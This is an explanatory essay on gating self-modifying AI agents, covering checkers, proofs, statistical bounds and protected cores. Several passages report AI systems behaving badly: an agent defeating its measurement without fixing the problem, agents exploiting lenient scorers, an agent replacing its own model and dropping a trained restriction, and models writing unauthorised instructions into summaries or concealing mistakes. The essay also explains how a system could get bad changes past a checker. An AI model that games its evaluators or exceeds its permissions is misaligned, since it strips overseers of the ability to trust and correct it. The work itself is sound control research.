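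Once someone has voiced an objection, others can often turn it into a condition that a checker can test. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected comments from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around them. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. In one review, a maintainer objected that a new feature would break code written for the old interface, and a test can check whether such code still runs. Of 644 AI repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) violated the reviewer's requirement, even though the task description included it.

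The researchers chose tasks in which a repair could pass one test and fail the other, so the 34% doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary work. They also discarded comments that were vague or impossible to verify, so the benchmark doesn't measure what share of objections people can write down. It does show that reviewers can do more than approve changes, because each rejection can supply a condition for the checker. A lever may become safe to automate once reviewers stop raising new objections to new proposals. The trading agent's operator could have written a limit on purchases after a sharp rise, but he would have had to choose numbers for a belief he held only in general terms.

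### A judge without a written condition

A company might also measure a model judge directly instead of writing rules. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) did this for merge conflicts, which arise when two people edit the same code in incompatible ways. A judge assessed 292 proposed resolutions that people had already labelled as acceptable or not. It passed none of the roughly 111 bad ones, but it also failed 64 (35%) of the good ones. If the bad ones count as independent cases, the false-admit rate is below about 2.7% with 95% confidence. The company would know more about this judge than about most handwritten rules, even though "acceptable" is hardly more explicit than "helpful".

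So the rule is too strict if it requires the condition to be stated in words. Labelled cases can define the condition by example, as long as the people who label them mostly agree. "Be more helpful" could become usable this way. If several managers gave the same verdict on most of 500 pairs of conversations, the company could measure how well a judge reproduces their preference. A judge could not settle the matter for them if they disagreed.

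But a measurement applies only to the kinds of cases it included. In a smaller test from the same study, the judge had to decide whether each of 20 resolutions was valid on its own, and it passed two of the four bad ones. The study also measured the judge on the output of merge tools but then used it to grade language models, whose mistakes may look different. A self-modifying agent makes this problem worse because each change can produce behaviour that isn't in the labelled cases. A written bound such as "no more than five retries" still applies to proposals that nobody anticipated.

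Taken literally, the rule isn't necessary, because a judge with measured errors can replace the written trigger. It also isn't sufficient, because a checker can accurately apply a bad condition, and because the rule ignores whether anyone can undo the change. Two of its three parts do seem necessary for any lever whose uses can be good or bad. The evidence has to exist when the gate decides, and someone has to have compared the checker with a trusted reference. Otherwise the company can't distinguish a working gate from one that gives everything 0.250.

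An imperfect trigger matters more when it can set off a wider range of changes. The company could automate one narrow change, adding an instruction to ask the customer first, by using a script that counts complaints and a judge that it has measured on labelled conversations. It should still have a person read any other edit to the prompt, even with the same script and judge, because a wrongly approved edit could mean three discounts or a cancelled account.

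## How much can a checker prove about a change?

A model judge with a measured error rate will still admit some bad changes. In principle, a checker could prove that a change is an improvement before it goes live. Statistical rules are weaker and only limit the chance of admitting a change that makes the agent worse. Many self-modifying agents select changes by their benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence still.

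### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The proof has to end in a specific theorem, which states that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the machine has such a proof, it makes the rewrite. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards,

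$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

where $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $t$ the present and $T$ the end of the machine's life.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so it has to prove that making a rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. This is why Schmidhuber can show that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the original search method. Checking the proofs is easy because the search can extend a proof only through six instructions, none of which can add a false step.

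The difficulty is in the axioms, which have to describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the rewards and the ways the environment may respond. An engineer can write down how a processor moves from one instruction to the next, but for the support agent, the company would also need axioms about how customers react when the agent asks them to confirm a cancellation. These axioms may use probabilities, but someone has to choose the numbers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the environment therefore rest on arbitrary assumptions and are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If the company writes an axiom that the question annoys 2% of customers when it really annoys 20%, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful change is useful.

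Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove, including those whose proofs are too long for it to find. He writes that "humans cannot do much either" where no proof exists. But people often accept changes on weaker evidence. For example, the company could try the confirmation question on 500 customers and keep it if complaints fell. A support agent that waited for a proof would probably never change its prompt.

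### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Proof runs into another problem when an agent has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. Suppose the successor will use the same rules of reasoning and act only on what it proves. The agent would like to argue that whatever these rules prove is true, so the successor's decisions will be sound. Löb's theorem blocks this step. Let $S$ be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Then

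$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } \big(\mathrm{Prov}_S(A) \rightarrow A\big), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A$$

where $\mathrm{Prov}_S(A)$ means that $A$ is provable in $S$. So $S$ can vouch for its own proofs of $A$ only when it can prove $A$ anyway. If it could vouch for every statement, it could do so for $0=1$. It would then have proved that it never derives a contradiction, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

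An agent tiles if it produces similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to establish trust along this chain the Löbian obstacle, a problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes a machine that is allowed to take some action once it has verified a sentence $A$. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine can then conclude that $A$ is provable, but not that $A$ is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result of the check is already known.

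Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$. The machine may prove that $A(n)$ is provable for every number $n$ and still be unable to prove the single statement that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$. For example, $A(n)$ might say that the agent's $n$th successor stays within a spending limit. The machine may also prove that $A$ is either true or provable without proving which. It couldn't act on either result under this rule, though both seem good enough to act on.

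Weaver's solution is to add a predicate $\Box$, read as "is assertible", for statements with a perfect rational justification. The system may go from $A$ to $\Box A$, but it has no general rule for going back from $\Box A$ to $A$. It can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which resolves both cases:

- If every $A(n)$ is provable, every $A(n)$ is assertible, and an axiom turns this into the assertibility of the statement that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$.
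- If $A$ is true or provable, each alternative leads to $\Box A$.

The machine can act in both cases if its designers let it act on assertible sentences. Weaver also proves that if the original system is sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The system doesn't establish that soundness itself, so people still have to trust the original axioms. They also have to decide that assertibility is enough to act on, because the system doesn't prove that assertible sentences are true.

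*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the Löbian obstacle, and it constructs two that avoid it. However, today's language-model agents don't reason in any of these logics.

A company can avoid most of the problem by keeping the checker fixed while the agent changes. A fixed checker can check a finished proof line by line without having to prove that its own logic is sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, similarly favours work that assumes a "fixed meta level", but thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

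### What no checker can decide

Even a fixed checker can't answer every question about a program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever close an account without asking. Given any program $Q$ that has no access to accounts, we can build a new program that runs $Q$ to the end and then closes an account without asking. The new program closes an account exactly when $Q$ finishes, so a checker that worked for every program could determine whether any such $Q$ finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

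The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and a cautious checker can still pass only the programs it can prove are good and refer the rest to a person. Such a checker never passes a bad program, but it also fails to pass some good ones. Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many for a checker to try them all.

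*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) shows how useful the cautious approach can be. In its method, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the program obeys the receiver's safety policy.

1. The receiver publishes the policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The supplier writes the program and the proof.
3. The receiver's own software works out from the program which statement needs proof.
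4. A small checker confirms that the supplied proof establishes this statement, and only then does the program run.

Finding a proof that a program obeys a policy may be hard, but checking the proof is mechanical, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program afterwards, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The supplier could be a self-modifying agent, even one that uses an unreliable model to write the code and the proof, because a faulty proof would fail the check.

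Suppose the support agent writes a new version of the tool that closes accounts. The policy could be that the tool closes an account only if the database holds a confirmation for that account, and closes at most one account per call. A proof that the new version follows this policy would cover every possible input, whereas replaying past conversations tests only the inputs they contain. The proof wouldn't show that the customer understood what they were confirming, or that the new version is better than the old one.

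No comparable method exists for proving how a prompt edit will affect a model with billions of weights. But if the agent can close accounts only through the proven tool, the limit holds whatever the prompt contains. Proofs are therefore best applied to the ordinary code around the model, which can enforce a few narrow limits.

### Limiting the chance of a bad change

Whether a change improves the service is an empirical question, and the most a checker can offer is a bound on its own errors. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a September preprint, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out a condition for adopting a change to an agent's harness. They are concerned that a change may repair failures but also make the agent worse at tasks it used to handle well.

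Let $Z$ be the share of its work that the current agent fails, and score each task from 0 to 1. The total effect of a change splits into two parts. The first, $L$, is what the change contributes on failed work. The second comes from the work that succeeded, where $D$ is the average size of the change in expected score, in either direction. Since some tasks succeed only sometimes, the theory divides each task between the two groups according to how often the agent fails it. In the worst case, every change in the second group is a loss, so

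$$\text{gain} \;\geq\; L - (1-Z)\,D$$

and the change is an improvement whenever $L > (1-Z)D$.

Suppose the support agent fails 10% of requests, and a new prompt line raises its success rate on those requests by 40 points. Then $L = 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.04$. Success rates on the other 90% of requests can shift by at most $0.04/0.90$, or about 4.4 points on average, before the guarantee disappears. Improvements on those requests also count against the change, because $D$ counts shifts in either direction.

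In practice, the company has only estimates. The proposed rule requires an estimated $L$ of at least $\tau$ and an estimated $D$ of at most $\delta$, and it also requires that

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate and each $\varepsilon$ is the error margin of an estimate. The main theorem says that the probability of adopting a change whose true gain is below $\Delta$ is at most $\beta$, an error rate that the sample sizes and margins determine.

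The theorem limits how often an attempt ends in a bad adoption, but it doesn't limit the share of adopted changes that are bad. If $\beta$ is 5% and the rule adopts only 2% of proposals, every adopted change could be bad and the theorem would still hold.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The model's weights and the scoring method stay fixed.
- Customers bring the same mix of tasks whichever version of the agent is live.
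- The failures used to write the change are separate from the data used to test it.
- After each adoption, the company collects new records for the new agent, because the old ones describe its predecessor.

The score also has to reflect what the company wants. If it can differ from the true value of an outcome by up to $\epsilon$, the guaranteed gain shrinks by $2\epsilon$. For example, if scores may be off by three points, a change with a guaranteed gain of four points could still lower the true value by up to two. Averages can also hide large changes for small groups. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the work that succeeded, its average change can be as large as $\delta/w$. With $\delta = 0.02$, a group that makes up 1% of this work, such as people closing a relative's account, has no protection.

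### How much evidence the bound needs

The rule measures changes task by task, which takes many runs. An agent that fails 10% of requests can't gain more than 0.10 from repairing them, so the error margins must add up to less than 0.10. The margin for the score on one task counts twice toward that total. Each version of the agent would have to run each task at least 738 times, using the paper's basic formula for that margin and 95% confidence on a single task. Covering many tasks at once takes even more runs. Tighter formulas might help, but an ordinary test of the overall success rate needs only about 540 cases per version to detect a five-point fall.

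Cai and colleagues tried validation on a smaller scale, with changes to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. They produced 288 outputs in three ways and tested the valid changes on 48 tasks in each of four settings. The target was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50 points on the others. The gate validated two of the 288. When the researchers later ran the changes on other tasks, 26% to 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the changes were produced, but these estimates were very uncertain.

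The gate rejected one good change because 48 tasks weren't enough to confirm it. The change's estimated contribution was 14.6 points, well above the target, but the lower end of the error margin was 3.8. Later runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the new set of tasks.

The experiment provides little evidence about the guarantee. Under the paper's condition, a target of 5 and 50 points ensures an overall improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

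A second rule in the paper subtracts only the losses measured for the particular change, so it can approve improvements that the first rule can't. But testing still takes more runs as the agent improves. For a fixed failure rate, halving the gap between the average score and a perfect one at least doubles the theorem's lower limit on the expected number of runs in the worst case.

### Can the agent still learn?

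A change can also weaken the evidence for later changes. Suppose the support agent adds a special instruction for each of 500 saved conversations that went badly. It may now pass all 500, but that is almost no evidence of how it will handle the next customer, because the agent has become flexible enough to fit any set of saved cases.

Learning theory calls this flexibility capacity. One common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Rules that divide points on a line using a polynomial of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so an agent that keeps raising the degree can eventually fit any labels.

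Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general learning guarantees if and only if all the models it could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Limiting each model separately isn't enough, because many simple models can together fit almost anything. In the paper's setup, an agent can lose its ability to learn even though it formally proves that each change raises its immediate utility. The paper calls this conflict between immediate gains and bounded capacity the utility-learning tension. The strongest negative results assume that the agent's utility rewards capacity itself, but the bounded-capacity condition doesn't depend on that assumption.

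The proposed safeguard limits capacity in advance and requires each change to reduce the measured error by more than $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error margin for any model in the permitted family, and $\tau$ is the minimum true improvement. With high probability, every admitted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If the true error starts at 10% and the best possible model has an error of 2%, a $\tau$ of one percentage point allows at most eight changes.

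For a finite family of $N$ versions and $n$ test cases, a standard formula gives the margin as

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\eta)}{2n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the margin fails for any version. The table shows the improvement that a change must exceed, before adding $\tau$, with 10,000 test cases and $\eta = 0.05$.

| What the agent may change | Possible versions | Required improvement |
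|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 20 prewritten prompt lines | 20 | 3.7 points |
| Set ten options with five values each | About 10 million | 6.3 points |
| Write any 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{100}$ | 21.6 points |

An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can't improve by 21.6 points, so under this rule it could never add a freely worded sentence, though it could still choose from the menu. This is a statistical reason to prefer narrow kinds of changes, in addition to the fact that mistakes in them can do less harm.

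The strict margin lets the company reuse the same test cases for any number of changes within the family. If it collects new cases for each change, it can use an ordinary test with a smaller margin. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data. Modern models often learn well despite their enormous capacity, so exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but doesn't show that learning will fail. The proofs also assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent's customers over several months.

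### Selecting by benchmark score

Most working systems use neither proofs nor these bounds. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) borrows Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a benchmark. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
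2. The parent examines records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model stayed the same. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files. The result no longer reflects what coding agents can do, but the method is still influential. The method uses the score to decide which agents should have more offspring, and keeps weaker agents because their descendants may do better.

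A good score is an unreliable guide to which agent to modify next. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding tasks and its potential to improve itself further. They propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks and its descendants average 38%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. Selecting by score would favour A, although B is the better ancestor. Finding this out requires building and testing some of the descendants.

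Cai and colleagues construct a theoretical case of the same problem, in which a first change is a real improvement but the resulting agent can no longer generate any change that would qualify. How much this matters depends on what is being changed. Adding a line that asks customers to confirm has little effect on how the support agent writes later changes, but a change to the tools it uses to edit itself could affect all of them.

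Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a safety test has the same limitation, because it covers the current version of a system and may not show whether people can still correct later ones. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If its changes to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections, it may keep passing familiar tests while new corrections have less and less effect. This is a position paper with a small synthetic study, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in deployed agents. A company could test for this failure by giving the old and new versions the same correction and comparing how far each applies it to new cases.

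Later systems add some protection against ordinary regressions. According to Cai and colleagues, HarnessX checks whether a change makes the agent fail tasks it had solved before. Self-Harness accepts a change only if it improves results on at least one of two task sets and worsens them on neither. MOSS, which rewrites the source code of agents in production, tests changes on failures from real use but still requires the user to approve each deployment. Other methods add formal statistical tests, either for one change or for a whole series.

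### Trusting the test

Some AI safety researchers raise a more general objection to approving changes by their test results. Suppose an AI system develops a new way to train safe models, and people judge the method only by testing the models it produces. They need a reason to believe that the tests would reveal an unsafe model, including one that a capable system had optimised to pass them. That reason has to cover the system that writes the changes, the setting in which it works and the tests themselves. But people who could justify confidence in this whole process would already have a method for producing safe models, with an AI system filling in the details. Testing would save them labour, but they would still need their own safety argument.

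They could instead study the AI system's method and its reasons for thinking the method works. This avoids relying on test results alone, but it again requires a reviewer, who has to judge arguments that may be harder to follow than the code.

The best reply to this objection is that recognising a good solution can be much easier than producing one. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if they could not find the factors themselves. Proof-carrying code works the same way, because the receiver needs only a policy and a sound checker. Those who raise the objection also accept that the argument for trusting a test could be simple, and that automating the details could still speed up the work greatly.

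How well this reply works depends on the property being checked. A short argument shows why the check is enough to establish that "the tool closes no account without a recorded confirmation". But nobody has a complete specification of "the agent is safe" to check against, and tests cover only a tiny part of what the agent might do. Proponents of the objection therefore recommend looking for a more restricted setup, in which people define more of the structure and the AI system has fewer options. For example, the support agent could choose its instructions from a menu of 20 lines that someone has already read, instead of writing its own.

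## What if the change touches the checker or the system's own permissions?

A menu of 20 prewritten lines restricts the support agent only while the agent can't add lines to it. Likewise, a trigger or a checker is a safeguard only while the agent can't edit it. Changes to these parts need separate treatment because each one alters how the gate handles every later change.

Suppose the agent proposes 200 changes a year, 20 of them bad, and the checker passes one in ten of the bad ones. About two bad changes go live that year. If the agent changed the checker to pass everything at the start of the year, all 20 would go live, and each would appear in the log as a normal pass.

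Blast radius and ease of reversal, which work as measures of risk for other changes, don't reveal the risk of loosening the checker. No customer gets a different answer on the day the looser checker goes live, so its blast radius is zero. The company can restore the old checker in seconds, but that doesn't undo the changes the looser one approved. The company would have to run all of those changes through the old checker and undo the ones that fail, along with whatever the agent did while they were in effect.

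A checker can also get worse without anyone loosening it on purpose. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected earlier, each round may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots. For example, the support agent's judge might wrongly count a conversation as resolved when the customer gave up. If the next judge learns from conversations the current one passed, that conversation becomes one of its examples of a good ending.

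### What belongs in the protected core

People can test a new checker on labelled cases. But if the system can edit the labels, or the program that compares the checker's verdicts with them, it could make a faulty checker pass. Further tests would have the same weakness if the system could edit them, so there must be some parts, called the protected core, that it cannot write to. Putting a file in the core means withholding write access to it, because the system could ignore an instruction not to edit it.

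For the support agent, the core would contain at least the following parts.

| Part | What could happen if the agent could write to it |
|---|---|
| The checker, with its prompt, model version and thresholds | Bad changes pass |
| Labelled cases and hidden tests | A bad checker looks accurate |
| The triggers and the list of levers | The agent gains new kinds of change |
| Permissions, passwords and access keys | The agent can act where nobody authorised it |
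| The log and the service that writes it | Nobody can trace a bad change |
| Saved versions and the program that restores them | The undo fails when someone needs it |
| Spending limits and the off switch | People can't stop the agent |
| The setting that determines which model runs | The agent can replace most of its behaviour at once |

The refund tool should also look up permissions in the core each time. If it relied on the agent's memory instead, a false record of a manager's approval would authorize a refund just as a real permission would.

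The agent shouldn't be able to read some of these parts either, especially the hidden tests. *Infinity Machine* describes a research agent whose hidden test data, scoring programs and passwords never enter the environment where it works. The system may edit its prompts, tools, skills and notes, and even its procedure for proposing changes, but not anything that would let it change its own grade. The core also records the agent's tool calls itself rather than relying on the agent's account of what it ran.

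Developers disagree about which parts of itself a system should be able to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. They also kept their system from changing the code that maintains the archive and picks parents from it, but they give computing cost as the reason, not safety. A later system from Meta and several universities can rewrite the procedure that generates its changes, while the evolutionary process around it stays fixed, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. Its score at predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand.

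A larger protected core can reduce performance, so developers have a reason to shrink it. The procedure that proposes changes seems the safer part to let the system modify, because its bad proposals still have to pass the checker. Letting the system modify the checker removes that protection.

### Three ways to keep the judge out of reach

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system that must propose changes to itself in a restricted language. In its first form, the language can express a new threshold or a newly blocked category of action, and little else. It can't express edits to the parts that judge the system, such as the evaluation program, so the gate doesn't have to recognise and reject them. Each proposal must also predict its effect on saved records, and the system closes any proposal whose prediction turns out wrong.

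Soni modelled the logic that issues permissions, checked all 291 reachable states, and found none in which an action went ahead without a permission. Soni then deliberately introduced three faults into the model, and the checking program found them all. This test guards against the problem seen in the gate that always returned 0.250, since a checking program that can't fail provides no evidence. In a later release, which lets the system improve its own abilities, a similar check covered all 72 combinations of inputs to the gate. In one real run, a small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out questions. The gate rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

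These checks show that the gate combines its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are true. If a faulty test indicates that accuracy improved, the gate will admit the change. The paper's only author also wrote the tests, and the paper states that its proofs leave out the learned component that scores risk. A system may also influence a judge that it can't name. For example, the support agent could mislead a model judge with cheerful confirmations, without editing the judge.

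The second design allows a much wider range of changes. McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, lets an agent draft any program, including a new version of itself, but the draft is only data until a separate component turns it into a running program. McCann treats this step as an action that needs permission, like sending a payment. Before allowing it, the component inspects the structure of the draft:

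- Is the draft well formed, with all the required fields and the section that sets its rules?
- Does it need any capability that the agent doesn't already have?
- Does it use only models on an approved list?
- Does it come from a sufficiently trusted source?

If the draft passes, a ledger records fingerprints of the old and new versions, the differences between them, and the evidence for the change. In McCann's example, a text classifier detects that its confidence is below 0.7 and proposes replacing its model with a stronger one. The inspector checks whether the new model is on the list.

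McCann reports 26 machine-checked theorems and 51 unit tests, 12 of them for the inspector. The main theorem establishes that no draft can start running without a recorded decision. It doesn't establish that the decision is right, and McCann writes that the design guarantees "mediation, not policy soundness". A structural check can't determine in every case what a program will do, because of Rice's theorem.

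*Infinity Machine* relies on tests as well as restricted access. Its gate first checks that a change edits at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and leaves every byte of the core unchanged. It then compares the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03, and the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much as the old one. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the change for human review, because a sudden jump may mean the change exploits a fault in the scoring.

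The table applies each design's rules to three proposals from the support agent.

| Proposal | Soni: restricted language | McCann: structural inspection | *Infinity Machine*: protected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the checker's pass mark | The agent can't express it | Rejected, if the agent has no access to the checker | Rejected, because the file is in the core |
| Issue refunds without asking | A person decides | Rejected, if the agent has no refund permission | Rejected, because permissions are in the core |
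| Offer three discounts before closing an account | The agent can't express it | Admitted | Admitted if the test scores hold up |

All three designs protect the checker and the permissions, at least in theory. Only the restricted language also stops the discounts, but in its first form it would stop every useful prompt line too. A company could use the restricted language for a few numerical settings and one of the other designs for prompts and code, and have a person read changes whose effects the tests don't cover.

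### A protected checker can still be wrong

The gate in *Infinity Machine* has evaluated only one change the system wrote for itself, four lines of advice drawn from earlier runs. They raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. This tested the cost limit, but the gain was far too small to test the rule about suspicious jumps.

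The scoring programs caused more trouble, even though no agent could edit them. Keeping the grading out of agents' reach also protected two of the operator's checks that were flawed and could be exploited for a full iteration. In two of the four incidents in which agents exploited a lenient scorer, they described the loophole in their notes before the operator found it in the scores. Reading those notes is therefore an easy safeguard, at least with agents that have no reason to hide anything.

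In later runs, an agent also wrote the scoring program. The core tested the program on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. One scoring program passed all these checks even though it gave better solutions lower scores. The tests had checked whether it accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked valid solutions correctly.

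Even if a system can't change its checker, it may be able to tamper with the evidence the checker uses. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop a model from claiming to have used tools it hadn't. They scored each new agent from 0 to 2 and kept the scoring functions hidden. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the false claims. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes by defeating the measurement without fixing the problem. Its instructions had told it not to change the part that the measurement relied on.

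If Zhang and colleagues had chosen by score, they would have picked the second agent. They caught the deception by examining what the agent had changed. They add that such cases were more frequent when they didn't hide the scoring functions, so hiding them helped but wasn't enough. The scoring functions depended on output from code that the agent could edit, which is the weakness to fix. For the support agent, the judge should read the messaging service's record of conversations, not the agent's saved copy.

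### May the system tighten its own rules?

Soni's system may adopt a stricter policy automatically after it passes the tests, but a person has to approve a looser one. The system scores the risk of each action and notifies people when the score reaches a cutoff. After several near misses, it proposed lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.59 so that people would be notified about more actions. The change passed every test and went live automatically, but raising the cutoff back to 0.80 would have required a person's approval.

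The rule is attractive because mistakes in the two directions seem so unequal. An unnecessary notification wastes a minute, while a missing one may let a harmful action through. A program can also determine the direction without trusting the system's description of its own change. Let $A(\pi)$ be the set of actions that the agent may take without a person under policy $\pi$. A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is a tightening if

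$$A(\pi') \subseteq A(\pi)$$

If the new policy removes some actions and adds others, a cautious gate should treat it as a loosening.

But a smaller set of permitted actions isn't necessarily better. If $v(a)$ is the value of allowing action $a$, negative for harmful actions, and a blocked action is worth nothing, then tightening changes the total value by

$$-\sum_{a \in A(\pi) \setminus A(\pi')} v(a)$$

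Blocking an action is a gain only if the action would have done more harm than good overall. Suppose the support agent closes 60 accounts a day, five of them by mistake. After complaints, it adds "close an account" to its blocked actions. The mistakes stop, but so do 55 cancellations a day that customers wanted. If staff take over the cancellations, this is a sensible emergency measure. Otherwise the company is charging people who have asked to leave. On a literal reading of the rule, the agent can't reverse the change by itself.

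Even extra notifications can do harm. If risk scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1, lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.59 would increase notices from 200 to 410 per thousand actions. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of prompts, so someone who receives twice as many notices might stop fewer bad actions. Soni's pipeline offers some protection because it also compares the new policy with the default on saved records. In an earlier test on three sets of saved records, tuning the thresholds eliminated missed detections without adding false alarms. The protection depends on whether the records include the harmless actions that a stricter policy would disrupt.

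*Infinity Machine* gives a small, real example of a rule that was too strict even though a person had set it. A fixed two-gigabyte memory limit stopped a valid evaluation before it finished. The author now sets the limit separately for each task and writes that such faults would have silently lost results.

I would therefore let an agent tighten its rules automatically only within a range that people have chosen, and only for a limited time. The old policy would return after, say, a day unless someone had confirmed the new one. Reverting gives the agent no freedom that a person hasn't already approved. The policy should also specify who handles the blocked work in the meantime.

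### Levers that nobody listed

These rules apply to changes that someone thought of in advance. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular tested a coding agent that maintained an AI application. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that users were getting wrong answers to certain queries, and Irregular told the agent to make sure the application handled them. Nobody had told the agent to train or deploy a model, but it replaced the one behind the application instead of changing the application's code. The same model powered the agent, so it also replaced its own.

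In a second test, the application refused too many questions, and Irregular asked the agent to fix that. The agent again replaced the model, and the new one lacked a restriction that Irregular had trained into the original. Both tests took place in a secured environment, where the agent had broad access to the computer. They show that an ordinary repair request can lead an agent to replace the model, but they don't measure how often this happens.

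McCann's approved list could have caught the replacement, but only if every change of model had to go through the inspector. An agent with full access to the computer can bypass the inspector, so a company can't rely on a written list of permitted changes. It has to identify everything the agent can write to, remove write access to anything that isn't on the list, and check whether the agent shares a model, file or account with the systems it maintains.

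OpenAI disclosed another unlisted way for a model to change its own instructions that month. During long tasks, a model may summarise its progress and continue from the summary, so what it writes there can act as an instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*, a model under test added an unrelated passage to its summary that described the model as free from the obligations of an assistant. OpenAI saw no difference in the model's later behaviour, but a gate that covers only the prompt and the memory files would not have checked the passage.

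### If the system tries to get its changes through

The main 2026 papers on self-modification assume a system that makes mistakes but doesn't try to get bad changes past the gate. Partial exceptions include Soni, who fed misleading evidence to the part that proposes changes, and *Infinity Machine*, which uses agents to attack new scoring programs. But most of the error rates, undo tests and bounds described so far come from ordinary proposals, so they don't carry over to a system that searches for weaknesses.

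A false-admit rate shows the difference. If a checker passes 10% of bad changes and a system can submit new versions of a bad change until one passes, the chance of success within $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^k$$

which is 65% after ten attempts. With a false-admit rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give almost the same chance. These figures assume that the system learns nothing from its rejections. Real checkers tend to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of case, so a system that found one of these could succeed every time. The gate should therefore count rejections and refer the matter to a person after a few similar attempts.

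Other safeguards weaken as well. Requiring a system to predict the effects of its change catches a system that doesn't understand the change, but not one that understands it and leaves out the harmful part. An agent's notes can reveal a loophole only if the agent writes them candidly, and OpenAI has disclosed that some models added instructions to their summaries to conceal mistakes. The rule about tightening also has a gap. Blocking the action "alert a supervisor" counts as a tightening under the definition above, because the agent can then do less. People should therefore keep the agent's reporting duties in the core, along with the off switch.

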